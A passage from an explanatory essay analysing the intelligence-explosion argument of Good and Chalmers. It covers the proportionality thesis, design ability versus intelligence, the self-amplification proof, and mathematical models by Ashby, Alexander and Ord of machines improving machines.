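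His evidence for the thesis is modest. He says the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet it seems to separate designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. This example links skill at design to the quality of what someone designs, but the separate-ability view questions whether intelligence is linked to skill at design. Someone who holds the effect view could add that Turing also knew a great deal of mathematical logic.

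Whether an increase is "proportionate" also depends on the measure of intelligence. If successive machines score 100, 110, 120 and 130, each improves on the last by the same amount. On a logarithmic scale, these gains shrink, so they fail the requirement that every gain be at least δ. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive judgements of intelligence.

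The journal that printed Chalmers's article published 26 responses to it. In his 2012 reply, he said he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

### Ten abilities and two meanings of "more intelligent"

Many people find Good's conclusion easy to accept because they switch between the two versions without noticing. Suppose intelligence consists of ten abilities, including design, and the best human score on each is 100. The table compares three machines.

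| Machine | Score on each of the other nine abilities | Design score | Average | Designs better than every person? | Surpasses people at everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor designer | 130 | 60 | 123 | No | No |
| Specialist designer | 60 | 130 | 67 | Yes | No |
| All-rounder | 110 | 110 | 110 | Yes | Yes |

Now consider this argument about the poor designer:

1. Its average is 123 and no person averages more than 100, so it is more intelligent than any person.
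2. Designing machines is part of intelligence.
3. Therefore it is better than any person at designing machines.

The premises are true and the conclusion is false. In line 1, "more intelligent" means having a higher average, but the conclusion would follow only if the phrase meant being better at every ability. Similarly, the javelin is part of the decathlon, but the winner of the decathlon may not have thrown it furthest.

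Using one meaning of "more intelligent" throughout the argument avoids the mistake. If it means better at everything, the poor designer is not more intelligent, and the argument does not apply to it. If it means having a higher average, the poor designer is more intelligent, but anyone making the argument has to show that machines with higher averages design better, and the poor designer is a counterexample.

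The specialist designer does not meet Good's definition either, and its average is only 67, but it designs better than any living person. If that skill extends to intelligent machines, it could start the loop by designing a successor that scores 140 on design, even if the successor scores 60 on everything else. Anyone who watched only the average would miss this. Design may depend too heavily on the other nine abilities for such a machine to be possible, but people would have to find out whether it does.

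Of the three machines, only the all-rounder surpasses people at everything, although Good might deny that 110 "far" surpasses 100. Its average is lower than the poor designer's, so a company that wanted to start an intelligence explosion would choose the wrong machine if it compared the two by their averages.

Some writers avoid the problem by putting design ability into the premise. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, begin with people building an AI that has "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". The specialist designer and the all-rounder could both meet that condition, but the poor designer could not. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore don't have to show that intelligence brings design ability, though they still have to show that people will build such an AI.

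### Better machines and more intelligent machines

Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines". But a machine can be better because it is cheaper, lasts longer or uses less electricity, and none of these makes it more intelligent. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, such as better dishwashers, without bringing an intelligence explosion any closer.

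Good's strict definition partly solves this problem, because it requires a machine to surpass humans at designing intelligent machines too. The averaging version doesn't require this, since "design" might be a single score covering engines, bridges and software, and a machine could earn 130 on it mostly by being superb at engines.

Surpassing people at designing intelligent machines is still ambiguous, because a machine may design faster or more cheaply than people without being able to design anything more intelligent than they can. Suppose people take two years to design a machine with an intelligence of 120, and this machine can design another with 120 in a week. It designs much faster than they do, but machine intelligence has not risen. Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. He calls an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence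 logically independent, although he thinks they would work well together.

His version of the argument needs the more demanding meaning. He infers that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. This follows if a better designer can design more intelligent machines, but not if it can only design equally intelligent ones sooner.

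### One person and a whole team

Good compares his machine with "any man however clever", so it has to outperform each person individually. But people usually build advanced machines in teams. A thousand engineers working together can design things that none of them could design alone, so a machine could surpass every one of them without matching the team.

Suppose the best engineer, working alone, can design a machine with an intelligence of 80, and a team of a thousand can design one with an intelligence of 120. The team builds its machine, which beats every individual at every intellectual activity. Working alone, this machine can design one with an intelligence of 100. That is much better than any person could do alone, so the team's machine meets Good's definition. But the machine it designs is less intelligent than the team's machine, so no explosion follows.

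Chalmers's repair does not exclude this case. The repair is that if humans designed the machine, and the machine is better than humans at designing machines, then it can design something better than itself. This works for a machine that one inventor built alone, because a machine that is better at design than its inventor can improve on the inventor's design, which is the machine itself. With a team, "humans" first refers to the thousand engineers who designed the machine together, and then to the individual engineers it surpasses.

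Chalmers's formal version is more careful because it requires AI₁ to be more intelligent than its creator, which means surpassing the whole team if a team created it. But he also defines AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and he treats it as true by definition that if there is an AI+, there is an AI₁. This doesn't hold when a team builds the machine, because the machine with 120 could be AI+ and still be less capable than the team that made it. The repair therefore works only for a machine that is better at design than its whole team of creators.

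One way people who expect an explosion can respond is to set the threshold at the team's level. The argument then works, but a machine surpassing the cleverest person would no longer be a sign that the explosion was about to start.

They can also point out that software is easy to copy, so a thousand copies of the machine could form a team. This is plausible, but the copies may not be as useful as a thousand different people. Members of a human team have different training and catch one another's errors, while identical copies are likely to share the same gaps in their knowledge. Research on people and cultures is needed to determine how much a team's success depends on such differences, or on knowledge inherited from earlier generations.

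Speed might compensate for a lack of variety. In 2012 Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He argued that speed and numbers might produce something very close to superintelligence even without better algorithms. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a machine could be far slower than this being and still outdo its creators, provided the work consisted of thinking and did not have to wait for experiments.

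A more modest response is that a thousand engineers working with a machine that beats each of them at design can probably build something better than they could alone. AI would then help build better AI, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. But people would still do part of the inventing, so the machine would not be the last invention they need ever make.

### Doing a task and getting better at it

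In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. He thought one of the strongest objections was that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. If a system uses machine learning to get better at understanding text or proving mathematical identities, that gives us no reason to think it can also improve the learning algorithm.

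In his later book *2062*, excerpted on Scroll.in, Walsh gives the example of Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. Its skill did not help it learn faster, and it did not improve the underlying algorithm. People made those improvements by thinking long and hard. Walsh argues that humans have similar trouble improving themselves. Getting better at a particular task is much easier than getting better at learning in general, and learning a second language is as slow as it ever was.

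Deep Speech 2 shows that a machine can be superhuman at one task and contribute nothing to AI research. Neither Good nor Chalmers denied this, since both were discussing machines with much broader abilities. The evidence from people is about improving oneself, which differs from designing an intelligent machine. People have made little progress in speeding up their own learning, but, as Walsh says, they have improved machines' learning algorithms. An AI system might likewise be unable to improve itself and still be good at designing its successor.

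Walsh aims the objection at Chalmers's claim that if machine learning produces human-level AI, "we" will probably be able to improve the algorithm soon afterwards. Chalmers uses this claim to show how AI would lead to AI+, and it has people making the improvements. Walsh also gives a separate answer to it, that progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially rapid nor easy. His distinction between doing and improving applies better to the proportionality thesis, where machines must do the improving.

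Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers by defining a superintelligence as superior to people in all domains, and therefore in engineering, computer science and AI research. This is the component view, and it succeeds against anyone who grants that such a system will exist. Walsh grants that machines will reach "super-human intelligence". If he means superiority in every domain, he can no longer object that such a machine might be unable to do AI research, and has to rely on his other arguments, such as diminishing returns. If he means superiority in most domains, or on average, Yampolskiy's reply does not answer his objection.

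Yampolskiy does not claim to have refuted Walsh's objection, which he calls probably the strongest of the six he discusses. He thinks a superintelligent system would improve the intelligence of its successors if improvement is possible, but he regards that possibility as speculation.

Walsh wrote in 2016 that any improvements to deep learning had come from people. AI systems now do some of the work of building AI, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so his examples are out of date. But his distinction still applies, because writing code that someone has asked for differs from working out how to make a more intelligent system.

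In the excerpt from *2062*, Walsh also asks what level of intelligence would set off a runaway process. He thinks it is unlikely to be below the human level, because people could then start the process today by simulating such a machine and using the simulation to build a smarter one. This argument fails for the specialist designer, which averages only 67 but which people cannot simulate unless they know how to produce a design score of 130. More generally, people can be more intelligent than something, such as a crow, without knowing how to build it.

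### Building a designer without a theory of design

Igor Aleksander, an emeritus professor of neural systems engineering at Imperial College London, criticised the argument in *Design and the Singularity: The Philosopher's Stone of AI?* (2012). According to Chalmers, Aleksander objects that the state of existing AI suggests human-level AI is far off, and that designing a system more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology.

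Chalmers accepts that the first point may count against human-level AI within years or perhaps decades, but not against his own claim, which allows centuries. He answers the second point by saying that people could copy a brain in enough physical detail to produce human-level AI without much theory, then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy. Artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by routes quite different from the human one, so people who used them would not need to understand human intelligence.

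The same reply would work against a demand for a theory of design instead of a theory of the mind. Engineers can explain how to design a bridge or a circuit, but it is much harder to explain how to design things in general. Yet natural selection didn't need a theory of design to produce people who can design. A copy of an engineer could presumably do engineering too, even if nobody could explain how.

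Chalmers acknowledges in his 2010 article that beyond a certain point, emulating brains better does not make them more intelligent, so some other method would have to take over. The remaining ways to produce a designer better than any person are evolution and learning. Neither needs a theory of design, but both need some way of telling good designs from bad ones. Breeders produced faster horses without understanding muscles because they could see which horse won the race. Chips are also easy to compare when the goal is to run a given program as fast as possible. For a more intelligent successor, the builders would have to decide what to measure, and a poor choice could give them the machine that averages 123 and cannot design.

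The lack of a general theory of design is therefore a bigger problem for recognising a general designer than for making one. On the component view, people would have to know that a machine is better than everyone at design before they could call it ultraintelligent. Without such a theory, they could test it on bridges, circuits and software but could not be sure that the tests covered every kind of design.

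In *Can Machines Design?*, Hein and Condat try to give a formal account of design, which they treat as the ability to find creative solutions and build tools and artefacts across a wide range of domains. They propose combining a formal framework for computational creativity with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical model of a self-improving program. In 2010 Chalmers noted that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine and that using one as a path to AI faced large practical obstacles. A formal account based on the Gödel machine could therefore make the idea of general design more precise without producing a machine that can design.

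## Chalmers's argument from design ability without a notion of intelligence

Both versions of the argument considered so far depend on what "intelligent" means. In the third section of his 2010 article, Chalmers gives a version that doesn't use the word, because he wanted the argument to work even if there is no single property of intelligence to measure.

Chalmers uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity people care about, such as doing science, making weapons or bringing about peace. If people can create systems with more G than they have, then G will explode unless something prevents it, and H will rise too if it is suitably correlated with G.

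In Good's argument, intelligence is both G and H. Chalmers instead suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H, so his version doesn't require deciding whether programming is part of intelligence. He thinks it reasonable to hold that people can create systems that program better than people do, and that those systems can create systems that program better still.

The choice of G also affects what a critic has to show. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, takes general intelligence as the quantity that is supposed to grow, so someone could accept its conclusion and still expect an explosion in programming ability.

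### The definitions

A parameter is a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. It measures a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when the first system has more of that capacity.

G′ (read "G prime") measures the ability to create systems with G. G′(x) is the highest value of G that system x can give to something it creates. Suppose G is programming ability, people have a G of 100, and the best programmer they can build would have a G of 120. Then G(people) is 100 and G′(people) is 120.

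G strictly tracks H if, whenever system a has more G than system b:

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

A system with 20% more G must therefore have at least 20% more H. Loose tracking is a much weaker condition. G loosely tracks H if, for every level y of H, there is some level x of G such that every system with more than x of G has more than y of H. Enough G guarantees any amount of H, but it may take a great deal of G to get a little H. H also cannot have a maximum. The percentage of exam questions a system answers correctly would not qualify, because no amount of G could raise it above 100.

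G is self-amplifying relative to a system x if it meets two conditions:

- G′(x) > G(x), so x can create something with more G than it has itself.
- G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream from x, meaning every system that a chain of creators starting with x produces, with G rising at each step.

The proportionality thesis is essentially the tracking condition with intelligence in place of G.

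### The proof

The argument has two premises. G is self-amplifying relative to people, and G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from people. The conclusion is that, unless something prevents systems from using their capacities, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels. The proof runs as follows:

1. Let AI₀ be people. Since G′(AI₀) > G(AI₀), people can create a system, AI₁, with more G than they have.
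2. Let δ be G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. In the earlier argument δ was a difference, but here it is a ratio.
3. AI₁ has δ times as much G as people. By strict tracking, it has at least δ times as much G′, so G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
4. People created AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least as high as G(AI₁). Therefore G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁), and AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times its own G.
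5. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every later system. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times its starting value, which eventually exceeds any level.
6. By loose tracking, a high enough G brings any level of H.

If δ is 1.2, G rises from 100 to 120, then 144, then 172.8. It grows about 95-fold in 25 generations and passes a hundredfold in the 26th. In general, a hundredfold rise takes log 100 divided by log δ generations, rounded up. It would take 49 generations if G rose 10% each time, and 7 if G doubled each time. The proof sets no limit on how long a generation lasts, so 26 generations could take two years or two centuries.

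The argument depends almost entirely on strict tracking. Without it, each gain in G could be half the previous one, as in the earlier example of diminishing returns, and G would level off.

The effect view also leaves unclear whether a "capacity to create" includes access to things like chip factories. Chalmers notes that a shortage of resources can count either as an obstacle to using a capacity or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He thinks the choice matters little for his purposes, but it changes which premise is in doubt. If G′ includes access to factories, strict tracking requires this access to grow along with programming ability. If it doesn't, the tracking premise is easier to believe, but a lack of factories becomes one of the obstacles that could stop the explosion.

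### A hundredfold rise in G with no change in H

Suppose G is programming ability and H is skill at judging which scientific questions are worth asking. The table shows both over 26 generations, with G growing by 20% per generation and H starting at 50.

| Generation | G | H with strict tracking | H with loose tracking | H with no tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 619 | 310 | 58 | 50 |
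| 20 | 3,834 | 1,917 | 66 | 50 |
| 26 | 11,448 | 5,724 | 71 | 50 |

In the last column, programming ability has risen more than a hundredfold, but scientific judgement has not changed. The first premise is true, and G explodes as the proof shows. But the second premise is false, so the argument does not establish anything about H.

The loose-tracking column assumes that H gains 10 points each time G grows tenfold. This satisfies the definition because H eventually passes any level, but it can take a long time. If G grows 20% per generation, doubling H to 100 would take 64 generations, and a hundredfold rise to 5,000 would take more than 6,000. Chalmers uses a more favourable illustration, in which a thousandfold rise in G brings a hundredfold rise in H, and that would take 38 generations. Anyone arguing for an explosion therefore needs some idea of how closely H follows G, because loose tracking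 could leave H almost unchanged for any period that matters.

### Weaker assumptions

Chalmers points out that the argument can succeed with weaker assumptions. As with the proportionality thesis, the tracking need only hold within one type of system and for enough generations. G and H might also amplify each other. For example, programmers who write better code and scientists who choose better experiments could make each other more productive, even if neither skill could sustain an explosion alone.

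The type of system can matter in practice. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for recursive self-improvement, describes STOP, a program that improves itself. The improved version helped when it ran on the language model GPT-4, but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. These failures would not affect a loop that used only GPT-4, but a loop that had to switch to a different kind of model could stall.

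The requirement can be weakened further so that G need only track H′, the capacity to create systems with H, rather than H itself. Chalmers gives the example of happiness. Better designers are not especially likely to be happier, but they might be better at creating happy systems. Similarly, a line of programmers with no medical skill might write a program that diagnoses illness better than any doctor. Diagnostic skill (H) would then rise in a side branch, the program, while the programmers knew no more medicine than before. They would still have to choose to build the program and have some way of telling whether its diagnoses were right.

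The loop could also start from a system far below human level overall, because the proof doesn't require AI₀ to be at that level. If G is self-amplifying relative to some much simpler system, the same steps apply. For example, a system with a hundredth of human programming ability that improved by 20% per generation would overtake people in 26 generations.

Such a system is hard to find. Chalmers mentions the Gödel machine, which existed only in theory, and evolution, in which less intelligent creatures gave rise to more intelligent ones. He counts evolution as an indirect example at best, because he means a more direct kind of creation. He thinks the clearest case is still people creating machines more intelligent than themselves, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent than people will have the same capacity.

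### Measuring the ability to build

Whether G tracks G′ can partly be tested by experiment, and there is already some reason not to treat a system's high score as a sign that it is good at building other systems. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a coding agent's own score can diverge from the performance of the agents descended from it. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of how AI agents evolve, found that current scores were a useful guide to further improvement on coding tasks, with a success rate above 55%. On general tasks, the success rate was below the 25% expected from choosing at random.

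A better approach is to measure a system's design ability by the systems it builds. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system in which a "meta agent" produces agents that do tasks. One measure in *Hyperagents*, explained in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), keeps the meta agent fixed, selects the agent it produced that does best on one set of tasks, and tests that agent on another set. This comes close to measuring G′ separately from G. *Hyperagents* also claims that its system improves "its own ability to improve", citing changes the system made to its own code.

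Programming may be too broad a choice for G. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, attributes the compounding to something narrower, the design of the algorithms by which AI systems learn.

### Self-description as a condition for compounding

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that a system's improvements can compound only if it is capable of introspection, which they define as simulating one's own operations well enough to find faults and correct them. Introspection in this sense does not require consciousness.

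Their model is John von Neumann's work on machines that reproduce. Von Neumann wondered why machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. He suspected that each generation gets simpler below a critical level of complexity, but need not above it. His self-reproducing machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The copier duplicates the tape, the constructor builds a new machine by following one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine. Later generations inherit any change to the tape that leaves this machinery intact.

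Zhang and colleagues replace construction with simulation. In their design, a program recovers its own source code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program, which then does the same. They use Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, to show that such programs can exist. For any rule f that always finishes and turns every program into a program, the theorem guarantees a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f is the rule "simulate this program, evaluate it and modify it", then e carries out that procedure on its own code.

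They also prove that, in their formal model, a finite, self-contained program that can direct changes to every part of itself must contain a description of itself and a means of reading it. They conjecture that a system needs this structure to sustain recursive self-modification, though the structure would not guarantee that the modifications were improvements. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change makes a program better, so their program evaluates only what happens within a limited number of steps.

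Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models have some information about the limits of their abilities, but they predict their own behaviour poorly and detect their own errors unreliably. Zhang and colleagues found no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They present this as an assessment of how the models are built, since the theorem alone implies nothing about any particular model.

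Introspection would be a precondition for G to compound. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether crossing the threshold would bring a sudden or gradual change. Their proof concerns a program that can rewrite all of itself without outside help, whereas Chalmers's argument requires only systems that can create better ones. People have no complete description of their own brains, yet his first premise assumes that they can build machines better than themselves at G. If they can, at least the first step does not require complete introspection. An AI system designing a successor could likewise read the successor's code, train it and test it without being able to simulate itself. The conjecture is therefore more relevant to a lone program rewriting itself than to a company where people, AI systems and outside tests contribute.

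### Correlation obstacles

Chalmers uses the term "correlation obstacles" for the possibility that G explodes but few other interesting capacities rise with it. Machines might become vastly better at programming without getting better at solving scientific or social problems, waging war or making peace. He considers it an open question how strongly other capacities correlate with G, but suspects that enough of them will to make any explosion "an interesting one". His main reason is that design ability should correlate more strongly with the ability to create systems that have a given skill than with the skill itself.

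Human abilities tend to go together, but the likely reasons may not apply to machines. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares intelligence to physical strength. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs because the muscles are similar and share a body, and because age, hormones and exercise affect them all. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a reply, argues that a general factor exists in people largely because they all have roughly the same architecture, while AI systems need not. Its example is a coding agent that learned to mine diamonds in the video game Minecraft but could not build a house because it saw so poorly.

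The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a broader objection. In a list that The New Atlantis reproduces, he says that intelligence is not a single dimension, so the concept of "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* answers him with a parody, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines". The parody argues in the same style that no machine can be larger than a person, because size might mean height, weight or volume, even though a lorry is plainly larger than a person.

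The parody works because a lorry exceeds a person in every dimension. A fishing rod is longer than a person is tall but much lighter, and lengthening it would not make it much heavier. Kelly may therefore be wrong that comparisons are meaningless but right that something can grow in one dimension without growing in another.

Chalmers's argument avoids the first part of Kelly's objection, since it needs only one capacity that people can compare across systems. But programming involves several skills, and one system might write faster code while another makes fewer mistakes. A defender of the argument can choose a narrower G, such as the ability to design learning algorithms. That makes systems easier to compare, but it becomes less obvious that their skill in medicine or diplomacy would improve along with G.

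Another reply to Kelly is that abilities would rise together if a single AI improved them all. If an AI with separate modules for language, vision and planning redesigned itself and made each module 20% better, the three abilities would be correlated even if the modules had nothing in common, because the same designer had improved each one. There could also be an economic reason for abilities to rise together. An AI might gain most by improving its weakest part, just as a carmaker with a fixed budget would not pair a superb engine with a worn-out gearbox.

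This reply supports Chalmers's suggestion about H′, since the AI needs to be good at building a vision module but doesn't need to see well itself. But the reply assumes that the AI can improve every module at a similar rate, which is doubtful. Automatic tests can show within minutes whether a program runs faster, while it may take years to learn whether advice about a marriage was good, and people may disagree even then. The economic argument also covers only the parts that a product needs, and a company selling a coding system has little reason to make it good at talking with patients.

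Chalmers's belief is therefore most plausible for abilities that are easy to test or that help with designing AI, such as mathematics and planning experiments. It is less plausible for wisdom, which he gives as an example of something that measures of intelligence might not capture well.

People who disagree about whether design is part of intelligence can still agree about whether a self-improvement loop will start, because that depends on whether some capacity amplifies itself. But they may expect very different results. If other abilities rise with programming ability, 26 generations could produce new medicines and weapons, but if none do, the result will be systems that are extraordinarily good at programming.

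## Mathematical models of machines that improve machines

Chalmers's proof covers any capacity that meets its conditions, so it does not specify what will grow or how fast. Anyone who builds a quantitative model has to choose a quantity, such as the selections a machine makes, the theorems it knows or the research it completes. Modelers have reached opposite conclusions about self-improvement partly because they chose different quantities.

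### Whether a machine can outdo its designer

An old objection to thinking machines is that a machine can never do more than its designer could, because it does only what it was built to do. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby answered this in "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" (1952) and again in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956). Ashby argued that a chess machine can outplay its designer if it learns from its own games, because its environment then contributes to the design. The later paper opens a chapter of his collected work, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, whose editors summarise the earlier one.

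In the 1956 paper, Ashby treats solving a problem as selecting an answer from all the possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. He calculated that if the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read in a suitable code, any given short equation appears more than a hundred thousand times a second. A mathematician differs from a doodling child mainly in rejecting the false equations. Building a machine that can solve problems its designer can't therefore requires amplifying selection.

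Ashby's model for this was the stoker, who does a little work shovelling coal and thereby releases enough energy to run a factory. Selection can also work in two stages. A man who decides which of two plumbers to call makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). Ashby also built a machine, the Homeostat, that had to keep four needles centred. When someone disturbed its connections, it tried settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until the needles were stable again. Ashby had specified what counted as success but had not foreseen which settings would achieve it.

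This answers the old objection, but selection measured in bits is not intelligence in the ordinary sense. The secretary's selection was 15 times as large as her employer's, but that does not make her 15 times as clever. Ashby said he had no intention of inquiring into the "real" nature of intelligence. His designer also has to specify in advance what counts as a good answer, and his argument does not show that the machine could build a better selector than itself.

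Speed is a further difficulty. Suppose an answer has a thousand components with a hundred options each. A machine that had to test every combination would never finish. One that could settle each component separately would need only 100,000 trials, which at one per second would take a little over a day. Ashby expected many social and economic problems to break up at least partly in this way, but he did not discuss whether the design of an intelligent machine would.

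### A theorem about designers who know their creation's code

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by measuring what a system knows. His measure uses ordinals, which are numbers for positions in an order. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω × 2, ω² and far larger ordinals.

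Computer programs can name ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only the program for 0 names 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 names 2. A program that runs forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, names ω. In general, a program whose outputs all name ordinals names the smallest ordinal above all of those. Alexander conjectures that each step to a new kind of ordinal takes more intelligence than the last. He therefore defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal above all those it knows how to name.

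His agents are heavily idealised. Each one is isolated from the world and lists what it knows forever. It knows every logical truth, draws every conclusion that follows from its knowledge, and knows only things that are true. A computer program could in principle produce the list.

Now suppose agent A knows agent B's code and also knows that B is truthful. Alexander shows that A must be more intelligent than B:

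1. From B's code, A can find a program, P, that prints every program B knows to name an ordinal.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything P prints does name an ordinal.
3. It follows that P names an ordinal too, and A knows this. P's ordinal is above every ordinal that B knows how to name.
4. A's intelligence is therefore higher than B's.

Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so there can be no endless chain of agents in which each one knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. Alexander thinks this result should interest even readers who reject his measure, since it does not mention intelligence.

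A machine that designs another presumably knows its creation's code and tries to make the creation's mathematical beliefs true. If the designer knows that those beliefs are true, then the creation is less intelligent than the designer. Learning from experience would not let the creation escape this limit, because at any moment it has made only finitely many observations, and someone could tell the designer what they were. Alexander claims to have shown that an intelligence explosion is not a "foregone conclusion", but does not claim to have ruled one out.

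Alexander also suggests that two machines, S and T, could design a third, U, with each writing part of the code and hiding it from the other. Neither would know all of U's code, so the theorem would not apply, and U might be more intelligent than both. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law, a biological principle that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. But if S and T later shared their parts of the code and knew that U was truthful, both would rank above U in intelligence.

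Real designers can avoid this limit more easily, because they seldom know that their creation is truthful. The developers of a language model have its code and weights, but they cannot show that it believes nothing false. The theorem assumes that designers know both the machine's code and that it is truthful, so it does not rule out their building a machine that ranks above them.

The theorem is also compatible with Ashby's chess-player. A programmer who knows her chess program's code could find every move it would find by working through its calculations by hand, but she loses because a two-hour game doesn't give her enough time. Alexander's measure ignores speed, so a machine could do a century of its designers' research in a day without ranking above them. A series of such machines, each designing the next, could transform AI research while their ordinals stayed the same or fell.

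Selmer Bringsjord raised another objection from the theory of computation in his response to Chalmers. He argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that intelligence is not the same as computational class. If people are in the ordinary class, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and the class may also include systems much more intelligent than Einstein. This reply does not answer Alexander's theorem, because the theorem ranks systems within the ordinary class.

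### The growth equation

Economists who model self-improvement ask how quickly a total rises, without comparing one machine with its designer. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out their usual equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = k × A^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the capability of AI on some measure, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that scales that rate. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that A reaches infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

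The value of r comes from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ (lambda) says how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many would do twice as much. It is usually lower, because people duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
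- β (beta) says how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. The higher it is, the faster progress slows for a fixed number of researchers.

With a fixed number of researchers and any β above 0, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because the population had.

AI changes this because it can supply the researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A be the efficiency with which they use computing power. The amount of research labour is then the computing power, C, multiplied by A. Replacing L with C × A gives:

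dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, then δ × C^λ is a constant, k, and r = 1 + λ − β. A therefore diverges whenever λ is greater than β, that is, whenever the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the research.

If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.3. When A doubles, the labour doubles too, which by itself speeds up research by 74%. But ideas also become harder to find, which by itself cuts the percentage growth rate by 29%. Together the two effects raise the growth rate by 23%, so the next doubling takes 19% less time. If β is 1.0 instead, r is 0.8. The growing difficulty of finding ideas then halves the growth rate, which outweighs the gain from the extra labour, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

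The table shows A for three values of β, with λ at 0.8, k at 0.5 a year and A starting at 1.

| Years | β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) | β = 0.8 (r = 1) | β = 1.0 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 21 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 2,154 | 20 | 10 |
| 6.6 | 4.6 million | 27 | 13 |
| 6.7 | Diverges | 28 | 13 |

The exact date of divergence is 1/(0.5 × 0.3), or about 6.7 years. After two years the three cases are still close enough that anyone measuring A with an error of about 20% would struggle to tell them apart. Ord similarly warns that the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences near the borderline, and that existing measurements of AI capability are rough.

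### What the growing quantity measures

In this model A measures efficiency, so when it rises, the same computers do more research of the same quality. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", which resembles hiring ever more researchers of the same ability. He regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he adds that an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled.

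The model also starts from AI that does research as well as people do. It assumes the ability to design AI systems, which Good's critics question, and calculates what follows, so someone who thinks that design is separate from intelligence can accept all of the mathematics.

One reason for measuring efficiency is that there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale can change how growth looks. In chess, Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, and a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. Ord points out that the growth of AI could likewise look exponential on one natural scale and linear on another.

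The choice of scale has less effect on whether a quantity diverges. If A rises without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But one measure of a system can diverge while another stays finite. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right completes about ten tasks for each failure. At 99% it completes about 100, and at 99.9% about 1,000. If it never fails, the number of tasks per failure is infinite, but its accuracy is only 100%. Ord uses this kind of example to show that a narrow measure can go to infinity without anything impossible happening.

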